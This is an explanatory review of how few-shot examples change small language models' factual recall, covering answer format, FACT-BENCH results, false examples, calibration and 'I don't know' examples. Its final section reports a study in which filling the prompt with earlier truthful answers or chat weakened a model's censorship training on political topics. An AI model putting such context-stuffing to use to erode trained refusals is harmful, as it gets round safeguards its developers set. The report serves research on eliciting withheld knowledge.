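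Much of the gain from examples probably came from getting models to answer in a form that the grading accepted, rather than from added knowledge. With examples, the 6.7B model beat the 175B model without them on Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more, since even with examples it was well behind the larger one on TriviaQA. The larger model's zero-shot answers must often have been marked wrong because of their form.

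The three sets differ in how strict they are about the form of an answer. TriviaQA accepts many versions. For a question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, it accepts "Duchamp" and even his pseudonym "R. Mutt". Natural Questions asks who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, and a reference answer gives the actress's birth name, stage name and dates of birth and death. Few models would answer like that without having seen similar answers. Brown and colleagues also suggest that the questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text.

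LAMBADA, another of their tests, shows the effect of form more directly. The model must predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that only one word should follow. Brown and colleagues replaced the last word with a blank and showed the model several completed passages. This raised the largest model's accuracy from 76% to 86% but cut the smallest model's from 43% to 22%. With a single example, the largest model was less accurate than with none. Examples therefore help only if the model can pick up the pattern, and the unusual format may only disrupt a very small model's predictions.

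### Form and recall in FACT-BENCH

*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to separate the form of an answer from its content. Its benchmark, FACT-BENCH, has 20,000 questions based on Wikidata and worded by a language model. The questions cover 20 subject areas, and the answers can be names, dates or numbers. Half concern subjects among the most-viewed quarter of Wikipedia pages in their area, and half among the least-viewed quarter. The researchers kept only facts whose answers also appear in the subject's Wikipedia article, so that models would probably have seen them in training.

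They then checked 2,000 questions by hand, replaced 201 that were ambiguous or unsupported, and gave the corrected set to 31 models, all from 2023 or earlier. The zero-shot prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, without explanation. The few-shot prompts also included up to ten examples, such as who manufactured the AMC Gremlin and how many floors Premier Tower has. Every model received the same examples.

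Yuan and colleagues scored each reply in two ways. *Exact match* requires the whole reply to equal an accepted answer after minor tidying, while *contains* requires only that an accepted answer appear somewhere in it. If the accepted answer is "Edgar Froese", the reply "The band was founded by Edgar Froese in 1967" fails *exact match* but passes *contains*.

| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, ten examples | Contains, no examples | Contains, ten examples |
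|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 14.65% | 35.05% | 35.20% | 36.75% |
| LLaMA-13B | 21.35% | 41.20% | 39.95% | 42.95% |
| LLaMA-33B | 27.25% | 48.90% | 46.55% | 51.10% |
| LLaMA-65B | 35.25% | 52.45% | 49.20% | 54.10% |
| MPT-7B | 3.45% | 30.45% | 30.35% | 31.55% |
| Falcon-7B | 23.60% | 30.45% | 30.05% | 32.25% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.45% | 40.75% | 29.25% | 42.60% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | 26.00% | 27.20% | 29.30% | 30.75% |

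Ten examples more than doubled LLaMA-7B's exact-match score, adding 408 right answers out of 2,000, but they added only 31 by the contains score, which counts any reply that includes the right answer. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from shorter replies. The pattern is even clearer for MPT-7B, whose exact-match score rose ninefold while its contains score hardly moved.

Model size made a much bigger difference than few-shot examples to what the models could answer. With ten examples in the prompt, LLaMA-65B scored about 17 points higher than LLaMA-7B on both measures. The larger LLaMA models also gained more from the examples on the contains measure, with 4.9 points at 65B and 1.6 points at 7B. That agrees with the GPT-3 results on two of the three question sets, but the difference is small compared with the effect of size.

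### How long replies distort the scores

Contains scoring can also mislead, because a long reply is more likely to include the right answer by accident. A model that lists 1906, 1907 and 1908 as possible opening years for a museum gets full credit if one of them is right. A base model may also answer wrongly, keep writing and mention the right name later. Zero-shot replies from base models tend to be long, so their contains scores are probably too high. If so, the ten examples added more than 31 right answers for LLaMA-7B.

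Both measures can also miss correct answers. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Washington" when the reference answer is "Washington, D.C.", and uses a language model as the judge instead. Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by accepting the alternative names listed in Wikidata. Few-shot examples don't always keep replies short. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, reports that the model tended to add extra information despite the examples in its prompt, so many correct answers earned no credit.

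In FACT-BENCH, comparing results with one example and with ten avoids most of the problem. LLaMA-7B's replies were already short with one example, since its scores on the two measures differed by only 0.9 points. Its score on the "contains" measure rose by 2.6 points from one example to ten, while LLaMA-65B's rose by 5.7. Among the seven base models with about 7 billion parameters, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.2.

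These figures leave out any help with recall from the first example, but they may still include some effects of form, because ten examples can show how to write names, dates and numbers, while a single example shows only one of these. A gain of zero to three points is therefore a reasonable estimate of what further examples did for 7B base models once their replies were short. LLaMA-7B scored about the same when the answers in the examples were false, which suggests that it relied mainly on the form of the examples.

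Ten examples raised Mistral-7B's contains score by 13 points, a gain that is harder to explain. Its zero-shot scores on the two measures were almost equal, so long replies were not the problem. The base version of Falcon-40B gained about as much, from 30.9% to 43.8%.

Most of Mistral's gain came from the first example, which took it to 39.8%. It is more likely that Mistral often failed to answer without an example than that one example helped it recall hundreds of facts on unrelated subjects. An empty or irrelevant reply fails on both measures, so the "contains" score doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the task or lacked the fact. Falcon's results support this explanation, because its instruction-tuned version scored 40.3% without any examples. The base model had probably stored at least as many of the facts but needed an example to show that the prompt called for an answer.

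### How many examples to use

Gains from adding examples shrink quickly. Yuan and colleagues tested the LLaMA models with every number of examples from zero to ten, and accuracy levelled off after three to five. Most other models also did about as well with six examples as with ten. GPT-4 was the main exception, improving by a further 2.6 points.

This is to be expected if the examples mainly show the model which task to do. In 2023, a different group, also led by a researcher named Pan, distinguished *task recognition*, in which examples help a model identify a task it can already do, from *task learning*, in which the model works out a new rule from them. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary of the findings, larger models and more examples both improve learning but do little for recognition. Answering trivia questions takes mostly recognition, because no rule connects a fact such as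 who founded a band to another such as how many floors a building has. A tenth example therefore adds little to what the first three showed.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Few-shot prompts also make base models a practical choice for factual questions. In every model family that FACT-BENCH tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions, the base model with examples scored highest. With ten examples, Mistral-7B scored 13.6 points higher on exact match than its instruction-tuned version, but LLaMA-7B scored only 4 points higher than Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from it.

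Khalil and Mourad found a similar pattern in newer models. They had models complete sentences such as "The area of X is" for 100 places, took the most common answer from 8 to 12 attempts, and accepted figures within 5% of the truth. The base version of Gemma 3 12B got 72% right, while the instruction-tuned version got only 32% with the same kind of prompt. The base model was right in at least one attempt for 84% of the places and the tuned model for 47%, so choosing better among the tuned model's answers could not have closed the gap.

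The loss depends on how the developer trained the model. Gemma 2 27B's base version led by only 8 points, 72% to 64%. The researchers picked each model's best prompt wording using the same 100 places they scored it on, which makes all the scores slightly too high. The smallest model they tested has 12 billion parameters, and they did not compare few-shot prompts with zero-shot ones. Their results support trying a base model with examples, but do not show how much of its lead comes from the examples.

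### Recovering facts after fine-tuning

Few-shot examples can improve recall more when earlier training has made stored facts harder to reach. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) studied *fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of data. They sorted facts about people, places and works by whether the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could already state them. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer at least once across ten few-shot prompts, each run many times.

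The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on known facts and another on the same number of unknown facts. They tested both on 2,000 other questions of the same types and scored the answers by exact match. The table shows each copy at the point in training where it did best.

| Prompt | Fine-tuned on unknown facts | Fine-tuned on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.25% | 40.30% |
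| Four examples the model had not known | 36.60% | 41.45% |
| Four examples the model had known | 39.10% | 41.75% |
| Four known examples with written-out reasoning | 41.55% | 43.45% |

Fine-tuning on unknown facts left the model 12 points behind. Four ordinary few-shot examples recovered about 11 points, and examples with a short analysis of the subject before each answer recovered 13. Apart from any correct guesses, the model must still have contained the facts behind the recovered answers.

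A likely explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts had taught one copy to produce plausible answers without using the facts it had already learned, and the examples partly reversed this. The answer format alone is unlikely to explain the recovery, because both copies had learned to give short answers in the same format, yet the copy trained on known facts gained only 1.5 points from ordinary examples. The recovery was less complete after longer training, when ordinary examples raised the score from 24.8% to 32.1%, although examples with reasoning still raised it to 39.0%.

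Gong and colleagues explain the effect with a graph in which links connect subjects to answers. They propose that training on known facts creates more links than training on unknown ones, and that examples temporarily supply some of the missing links. Their proof assumes that the links added by the examples overlap more with those of the better-trained copy. It therefore offers a possible explanation of how examples close the gap, but doesn't establish that they work this way in a real model.

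The reported recovery is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the copy trained on unknown facts. Examples also did not help every model. The accuracy of a copy of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on known facts fell from 36.1% to 31.4% when ordinary examples were added. In biographies, which tested longer answers, examples raised or lowered the accuracy of the copies trained on unfamiliar material by less than two points.

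These results matter most to people who use fine-tuned versions of small models. If a fine-tuned model seems to know less than the original, adding a few examples to the prompt may close much of the gap. The prompt with examples in *Knowing but Not Saying* had a similar effect, although the problem there was mostly the form of the answers.

### Current small models

Few studies of small instruction-tuned models released since 2024 compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts on ordinary closed-book questions, partly because researchers often make examples a fixed part of the test. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025), for instance, puts two examples before every question to keep the answers short, so its results cannot show what the examples contribute.

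FACT-BENCH is therefore still the best guide, despite its age. With ten examples, the "contains" scores of its five instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters changed by between −1.8 and +1.5 points. Newer models follow instructions better, so they may learn even less about answer format from examples, but this is an untested guess.

Two newer studies report much larger effects, but neither measures simple recall. OnionEval, by Sun and colleagues, tested whether models could judge a claim inside a short story. In one story, a book's author states that tulips are generally black, a reader called Mike thinks they are generally purple, and the model has to say whether Mike is right. Llama 3.1 8B judged 98% of such claims correctly when they stood alone, so it clearly had the knowledge. The table shows how accurately it and a smaller model judged the claims in the stories.

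| Examples in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 13.7% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 61.1% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 66.0% |

The 8B model improved greatly and the 3B model much less, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's limited capacity to learn from examples. However, random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so scores near zero suggest that the models misread the question or failed to give a usable answer, rather than lacked the facts. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the models to think step by step but also to reply with only "yes" or "no".

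The published template also gives Mike the true belief, so the right answer always seems to be "yes". If the examples followed the same template, a model could have improved by copying their answer. The paper also gives conflicting zero-shot scores for the 3B model, 0.9% in a table and 23.9% in the text, so it is unclear how much the examples helped overall. If the higher figure is correct, the model scored slightly lower even with five examples than with none.

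In *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026) asked models 99 questions in Burmese about mpox. An automatic classifier compared each reply with a reference answer, and the researchers counted contradictions as hallucinations. The results varied by model.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLM 1.5B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
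| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 70B | 8.1% | 5.6% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% |

With three examples instead of none, Llama 3.1 8B contradicted the reference answers less than half as often, while the 70B model contradicted them about twice as often. There were so few questions that each change amounts to roughly ten replies. The measure also favors vague replies, because a reply that makes no specific claim can't contradict the reference answer. SeaLLM had the lowest rate without examples, but 40% to 50% of its replies were very generic. The lower rate for Llama 3.1 8B could therefore reflect more correct answers or less specific ones.

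In the same study, changing the prompt barely affected answers in Armenian. Trivedi and colleagues attribute this to the more clear-cut reference answers in that test, which left less room for differences in style. But they tested only 50 Armenian questions per model, and for most replies their classifier gave no clear result on whether the reply agreed with the reference answer, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the examples.

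## When few-shot examples make answers less reliable

On FACT-BENCH, LLaMA-7B scored about the same whether the answers in its ten examples were true or false, but larger models' scores depended on this. With false answers in the prompt, LLaMA-65B got fewer questions right than LLaMA-7B. True examples can also make a model too confident or lead it to decline questions it could have answered.

### False answers in the examples

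Earlier research had suggested that the answers in examples hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models examples with random answers, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. Those examples still showed the format and the possible answers. A few examples can cover the possible answers in a classification task, which may have only two, such as "positive" and "negative", but not the thousands possible for a factual question.

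Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on closed-book questions, replacing the answer in each of their ten examples with a random answer of the same type. In one example, they changed Henry Curtis's military branch from the Royal Navy to the United States Marine Corps, which looks plausible to anyone who has never heard of him.

Exact-match accuracy fell from 52.45% to 29.45% for LLaMA-65B, from 53.45% to 37.05% for Falcon-180B, and from 48.9% to 43.2% for LLaMA-33B. Smaller models' scores stayed about the same. Instruction-tuned models lost less accuracy than their base models.

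In a follow-up, the researchers collected 32 questions that each model had answered correctly and 32 that it had answered incorrectly. They then paired the questions in both sets with false answers and used them as examples.

| Model | False examples in the prompt | Score with ten true examples | False answers to questions it got right | False answers to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
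| LLaMA-13B | 32 | 41.3% | 24.5% | 40.8% |
| LLaMA-33B | 10 | 48.3% | 42.2% | 46.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 10 | 52.5% | 26.6% | 42.9% |

Most of the harm came from examples that gave false answers to questions the model could answer correctly. False answers to questions it couldn't answer still lowered LLaMA-65B's score by nearly 10 points, perhaps because the model had stored some of those facts but failed to retrieve them. With ten false examples, both kinds had the same effect on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. With 32, the model scored 30% when the false answers were to questions it could answer and 41% when they were to questions it couldn't.

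Yuan and colleagues point out that larger models have learned more of the facts in a random set of examples, so more of the false answers contradict what they have learned. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-7B's score stayed flat even when every example contradicted something it had learned. Larger models are also better at learning a new task from examples. Here the examples imply the task of giving a false answer of the right type, which a model can pick up only if it detects that the answers are false and continues the pattern. LLaMA-13B needed more examples than LLaMA-65B before its score dropped sharply, which fits this explanation.

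LLaMA-7B's resistance may therefore be a side effect of learning little from examples beyond their format. The resistance didn't extend to fine-tuning, where its zero-shot score was 10.75% after training on false answers and 28.75% after training on true ones. Every example in the few-shot prompts was false, so the experiments don't show how much harm one false example in ten would do.

### False rules in newer models

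Newer small models follow false examples if the examples share a rule. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 prompts based on 700 false theories in subjects from physics to history. Each prompt contains a description of a theory, several examples that apply it, and a question whose answer under the theory differs from the textbook answer. The wording suggests that the theory is, for instance, someone's personal view, but never labels it false.

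The researchers counted only replies that matched one of the two answers, and measured the share of these that matched the textbooks. Among Qwen3 base models, that share fell from 27.6% at 0.6B to 24.1% at 14B, while accuracy on a general test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. Li and colleagues call the fall in textbook answers inverse scaling, but 3.5 points is very little for a 23-fold increase in size. More importantly, both sizes gave the theory's answer about three times out of four.

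The examples misled the models more than the description of the theory did. Removing the examples raised the share of textbook answers by 30 points on average, while removing only the description raised it by 7.5. Leading commercial models were vulnerable too. GPT-5.6 Sol gave textbook answers 55% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%.

A 0.6B model may follow these examples, even though LLaMA-7B ignored false ones, because a rule leads to a specific answer. The model can work out what the theory implies without knowing the theory is false. In FACT-BENCH, Henry Curtis's false military service doesn't indicate which false answer to give to the next question. Li and colleagues' scores may also exaggerate the problem, because when every example applies a theory, a reasonable person might assume the next question is about the theory too.

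Larger models may cope better with a single false statement than with a consistent set of them, because a single statement contradicts what the model learned in training without setting a pattern to continue. In an example from *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a multiple-choice question about a Python operator includes a hint pointing to the wrong option. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both correctly recalled what the operator does, but the 8B model then followed the hint and the 70B model rejected it.

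### Choosing among true examples

If examples that contradict a model's knowledge do so much harm, true examples that match its knowledge might help. *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) tested this, mainly on Llama 2 13B, using questions with several right answers. The study compared four kinds of prompt, each with five true examples. The scores below combine the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of all the right answers that the model gave.

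| Examples | AmbigQA | QAMPARI | QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 18.0 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Model knew none of the answers | 17.2 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| Model knew about half | 18.5 | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| Model knew all or nearly all | 18.3 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

Half-known examples did best on all three datasets, but beat random ones by at most a point. Lee and colleagues suggest that unknown examples may encourage a model to make up plausible answers, and that half-known ones may encourage both recall and educated guesses. The evidence for the first idea is weak, because unknown examples did worse than random ones only on AmbigQA. Yuan and colleagues also saw little difference between known and unknown examples when the answers were true. Checking that the examples are true is worth much more of a user's effort than finding out which ones the model already knows.

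Models also copy features of examples that are unrelated to the facts. When the examples listed their answers alphabetically, Llama 2's answers followed alphabetical order about 94% of the time, compared with about 55% after randomly ordered lists. It also gave about 1.5 more answers per question. Starting the lists with the answers the model had learned best often improved its score. The order of the examples themselves can also matter. Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the most relevant examples help most at the end of the prompt.

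Variety matters more when the model has to work out the task from the examples. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), a model had to infer a hidden rule from two, four or eight examples. Accuracy was higher when the examples fitted only one rule than when they fitted several, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. An ordinary factual question already makes the task clear, so ambiguous examples should do less harm there.

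### How examples change confidence

Examples can make a model more accurate and yet make its confidence a poorer guide to which answers are right. The usual measure of this is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

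Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten with 60% confidence and gets six right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which here is the average of the two gaps, is 10 points.

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its answer. The table shows how well LLaMA-7B classified film reviews as positive or negative.

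| Examples | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 9.8 points |
| 2 | 87.7% | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 91.7% | 10.8 points |
| 8 | 95.4% | 6.4 points |

The second example made the model more accurate but worse calibrated. By eight examples, both accuracy and calibration had improved. The examples had to be different from one another. Repeating one example to fill the same space brought accuracy to only 61% or 82%, depending on how it was repeated.

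Calibration did not recover in every task. LLaMA-30B's ECE on film reviews rose from 8.3 points with no examples to 16.3 with one, then returned to 8.0 with eight. On a set of common-sense questions, it rose from 4.8 to 23.2 with one example and 28.9 with eight, although accuracy improved from 36% to 65%. The prompts for these questions included written-out reasoning, which can itself make calibration worse. The low initial ECE was of limited use, since a model that is usually wrong is well calibrated if its confidence is also low. On news classification, by contrast, the first example cut the ECE from 26.1 to 4.3.

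The overconfidence may arise because examples make answers of the right form more likely, whether or not they are true. If a base model already gives Darkhan a higher probability than Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia, examples raise the probability of Darkhan further by making other kinds of text less likely.

ECE can also improve without making wrong answers any easier to spot. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, varied the number of examples given to a version of GPT-3. More examples lowered the ECE but not a second measure, the *macro-average calibration error*:

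MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − confidence over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers)

If a model gives 70% confidence to every answer and 70% of its answers are right, its ECE is zero. Its MacroCE is ½ × (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.5, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that examples make a model more consistent on questions it can answer, but may also raise its confidence on those it can't. This is their interpretation of the overall trend, since MacroCE combines both kinds of question in one score.

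For current small models, the best evidence comes from *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It compared a model's stated confidence on each question with how often the model got that question right over many attempts, then averaged the squared differences to get a *Brier score*. For example, a stated confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 60% give a squared difference of 0.3², or 0.09. Three few-shot examples made the score slightly worse for Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss 20B on the factual questions in TriviaQA, but slightly better on a set of school mathematics problems. The effect on recent models thus seems small.

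### Examples that end in "I don't know"

A user might try to prevent false answers by including some examples in which the reply is "I don't know". From these, a model could learn to decline when it lacks the answer, or it could learn only to decline at a certain rate, such as three questions in ten.

The rule is hard to teach because the declined questions must be ones that this model can't answer. Someone who chooses them by how obscure they seem will sometimes pick one it can answer. The model may also learn a superficial pattern, such as declining every question about a date.

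Nguyen and colleagues measured a margin that is positive when a model leans towards answering, which helps show the difference. Across their ten models, an average of 27% of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in Qwen3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. They did not test few-shot examples, but a small calculation shows what effect these might have.

Suppose a model faces three questions it can answer correctly, with margins of 5, 3 and 1, and three it can't, with margins of 4, 2 and 0.5. It answers all six and gets three wrong. If examples make refusals more likely by lowering every margin by 2.5, it answers only the questions that had margins of 5, 4 and 3. It avoids two errors but loses one right answer. That may be worthwhile, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. To improve that, the examples would have to lower the margins more on questions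 it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index to measure this ability in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* The index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a harder question, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. To estimate it, the researchers first let a model refuse questions, then made it answer the ones it had refused. The second step also shows how many of the refused questions the model would have answered correctly.

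The researchers gave five models SimpleQA questions with four prompts. The prompts differed in how strongly they urged caution and in the share of examples left unanswered. The table compares the prompts that produced the most and fewest refusals. They normalised the changes so that different measures can be compared.

| Measure | Average change | Change for Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | +0.98 | +2.04 |
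| Right answers, as a share of all questions | −0.80 | −1.31 |
| Right answers, as a share of those attempted | +0.49 | +0.96 |
| Refusal Index | +0.07 | +0.42 |

On average, the cautious prompts made the models refuse more often and lose many right answers, but barely changed the link between refusals and difficulty. The answers they still gave were more often right, as in the calculation with margins. Gemma 3 12B, the smallest of the five models, improved the most on the index but also lost the most right answers. Because the instructions and the examples changed together, the effect of the examples alone can't be determined from these results, and the effect on models under 10B may differ.

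Even simply inviting a model to abstain can reduce the number of correct answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option led models to abstain on problems they could solve. Inviting abstention also offers limited protection when the prompt contains false information. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small Qwen, Phi and Llama models misleading passages. When the models did not abstain, 60% of their answers repeated the falsehood and only 4% were correct.

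Ordinary few-shot examples answer every question, so they may teach a model not to decline. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test on legal safety, one example improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy more than any other model's, possibly by reducing refusals. Some of those refusals probably came from safety training rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Truthful examples and censored topics

Examples that have little to do with the question can also make a model less likely to refuse. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested Qwen3 32B on political topics that its developer had trained it to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The model often refuses to discuss these topics or makes false statements about them, but it occasionally answers truthfully, so it must have stored at least some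 of the facts.

The researchers preceded each test question with 16 TruthfulQA questions and truthful answers the model had given to them earlier. A second model then rated the replies from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The examples clearly raised these honesty scores, although they contained nothing about the censored topics. The method worked on an 8B Qwen3 model and on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

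More examples did not always help. The benefit for Qwen3 32B peaked at 16 examples and had begun to shrink at 32. The researchers tuned the number of examples on only ten questions, so the exact peak is uncertain.

Ordinary chat on unrelated subjects also made the answers more honest. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from filling the prompt with earlier conversation, which may weaken the effect of censorship training. If so, it would matter much less whether the examples are truthful than whether they are included at all. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, examples with true answers raised LLaMA-65B's exact-match score, but the same examples with false answers lowered it below the score with no examples.

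The benefit may not carry over to ordinary questions, because the causes of failure are different. Qwen3 had stored facts that later training trained it to withhold, and the researchers chose questions that it often answered falsely. A small model that gives the wrong founding year for a museum has usually had no such training, and it may never have stored the date. If earlier conversation weakens trained refusals in general, it could even make a model less likely to say "I don't know", though Casademunt and colleagues did not test this.
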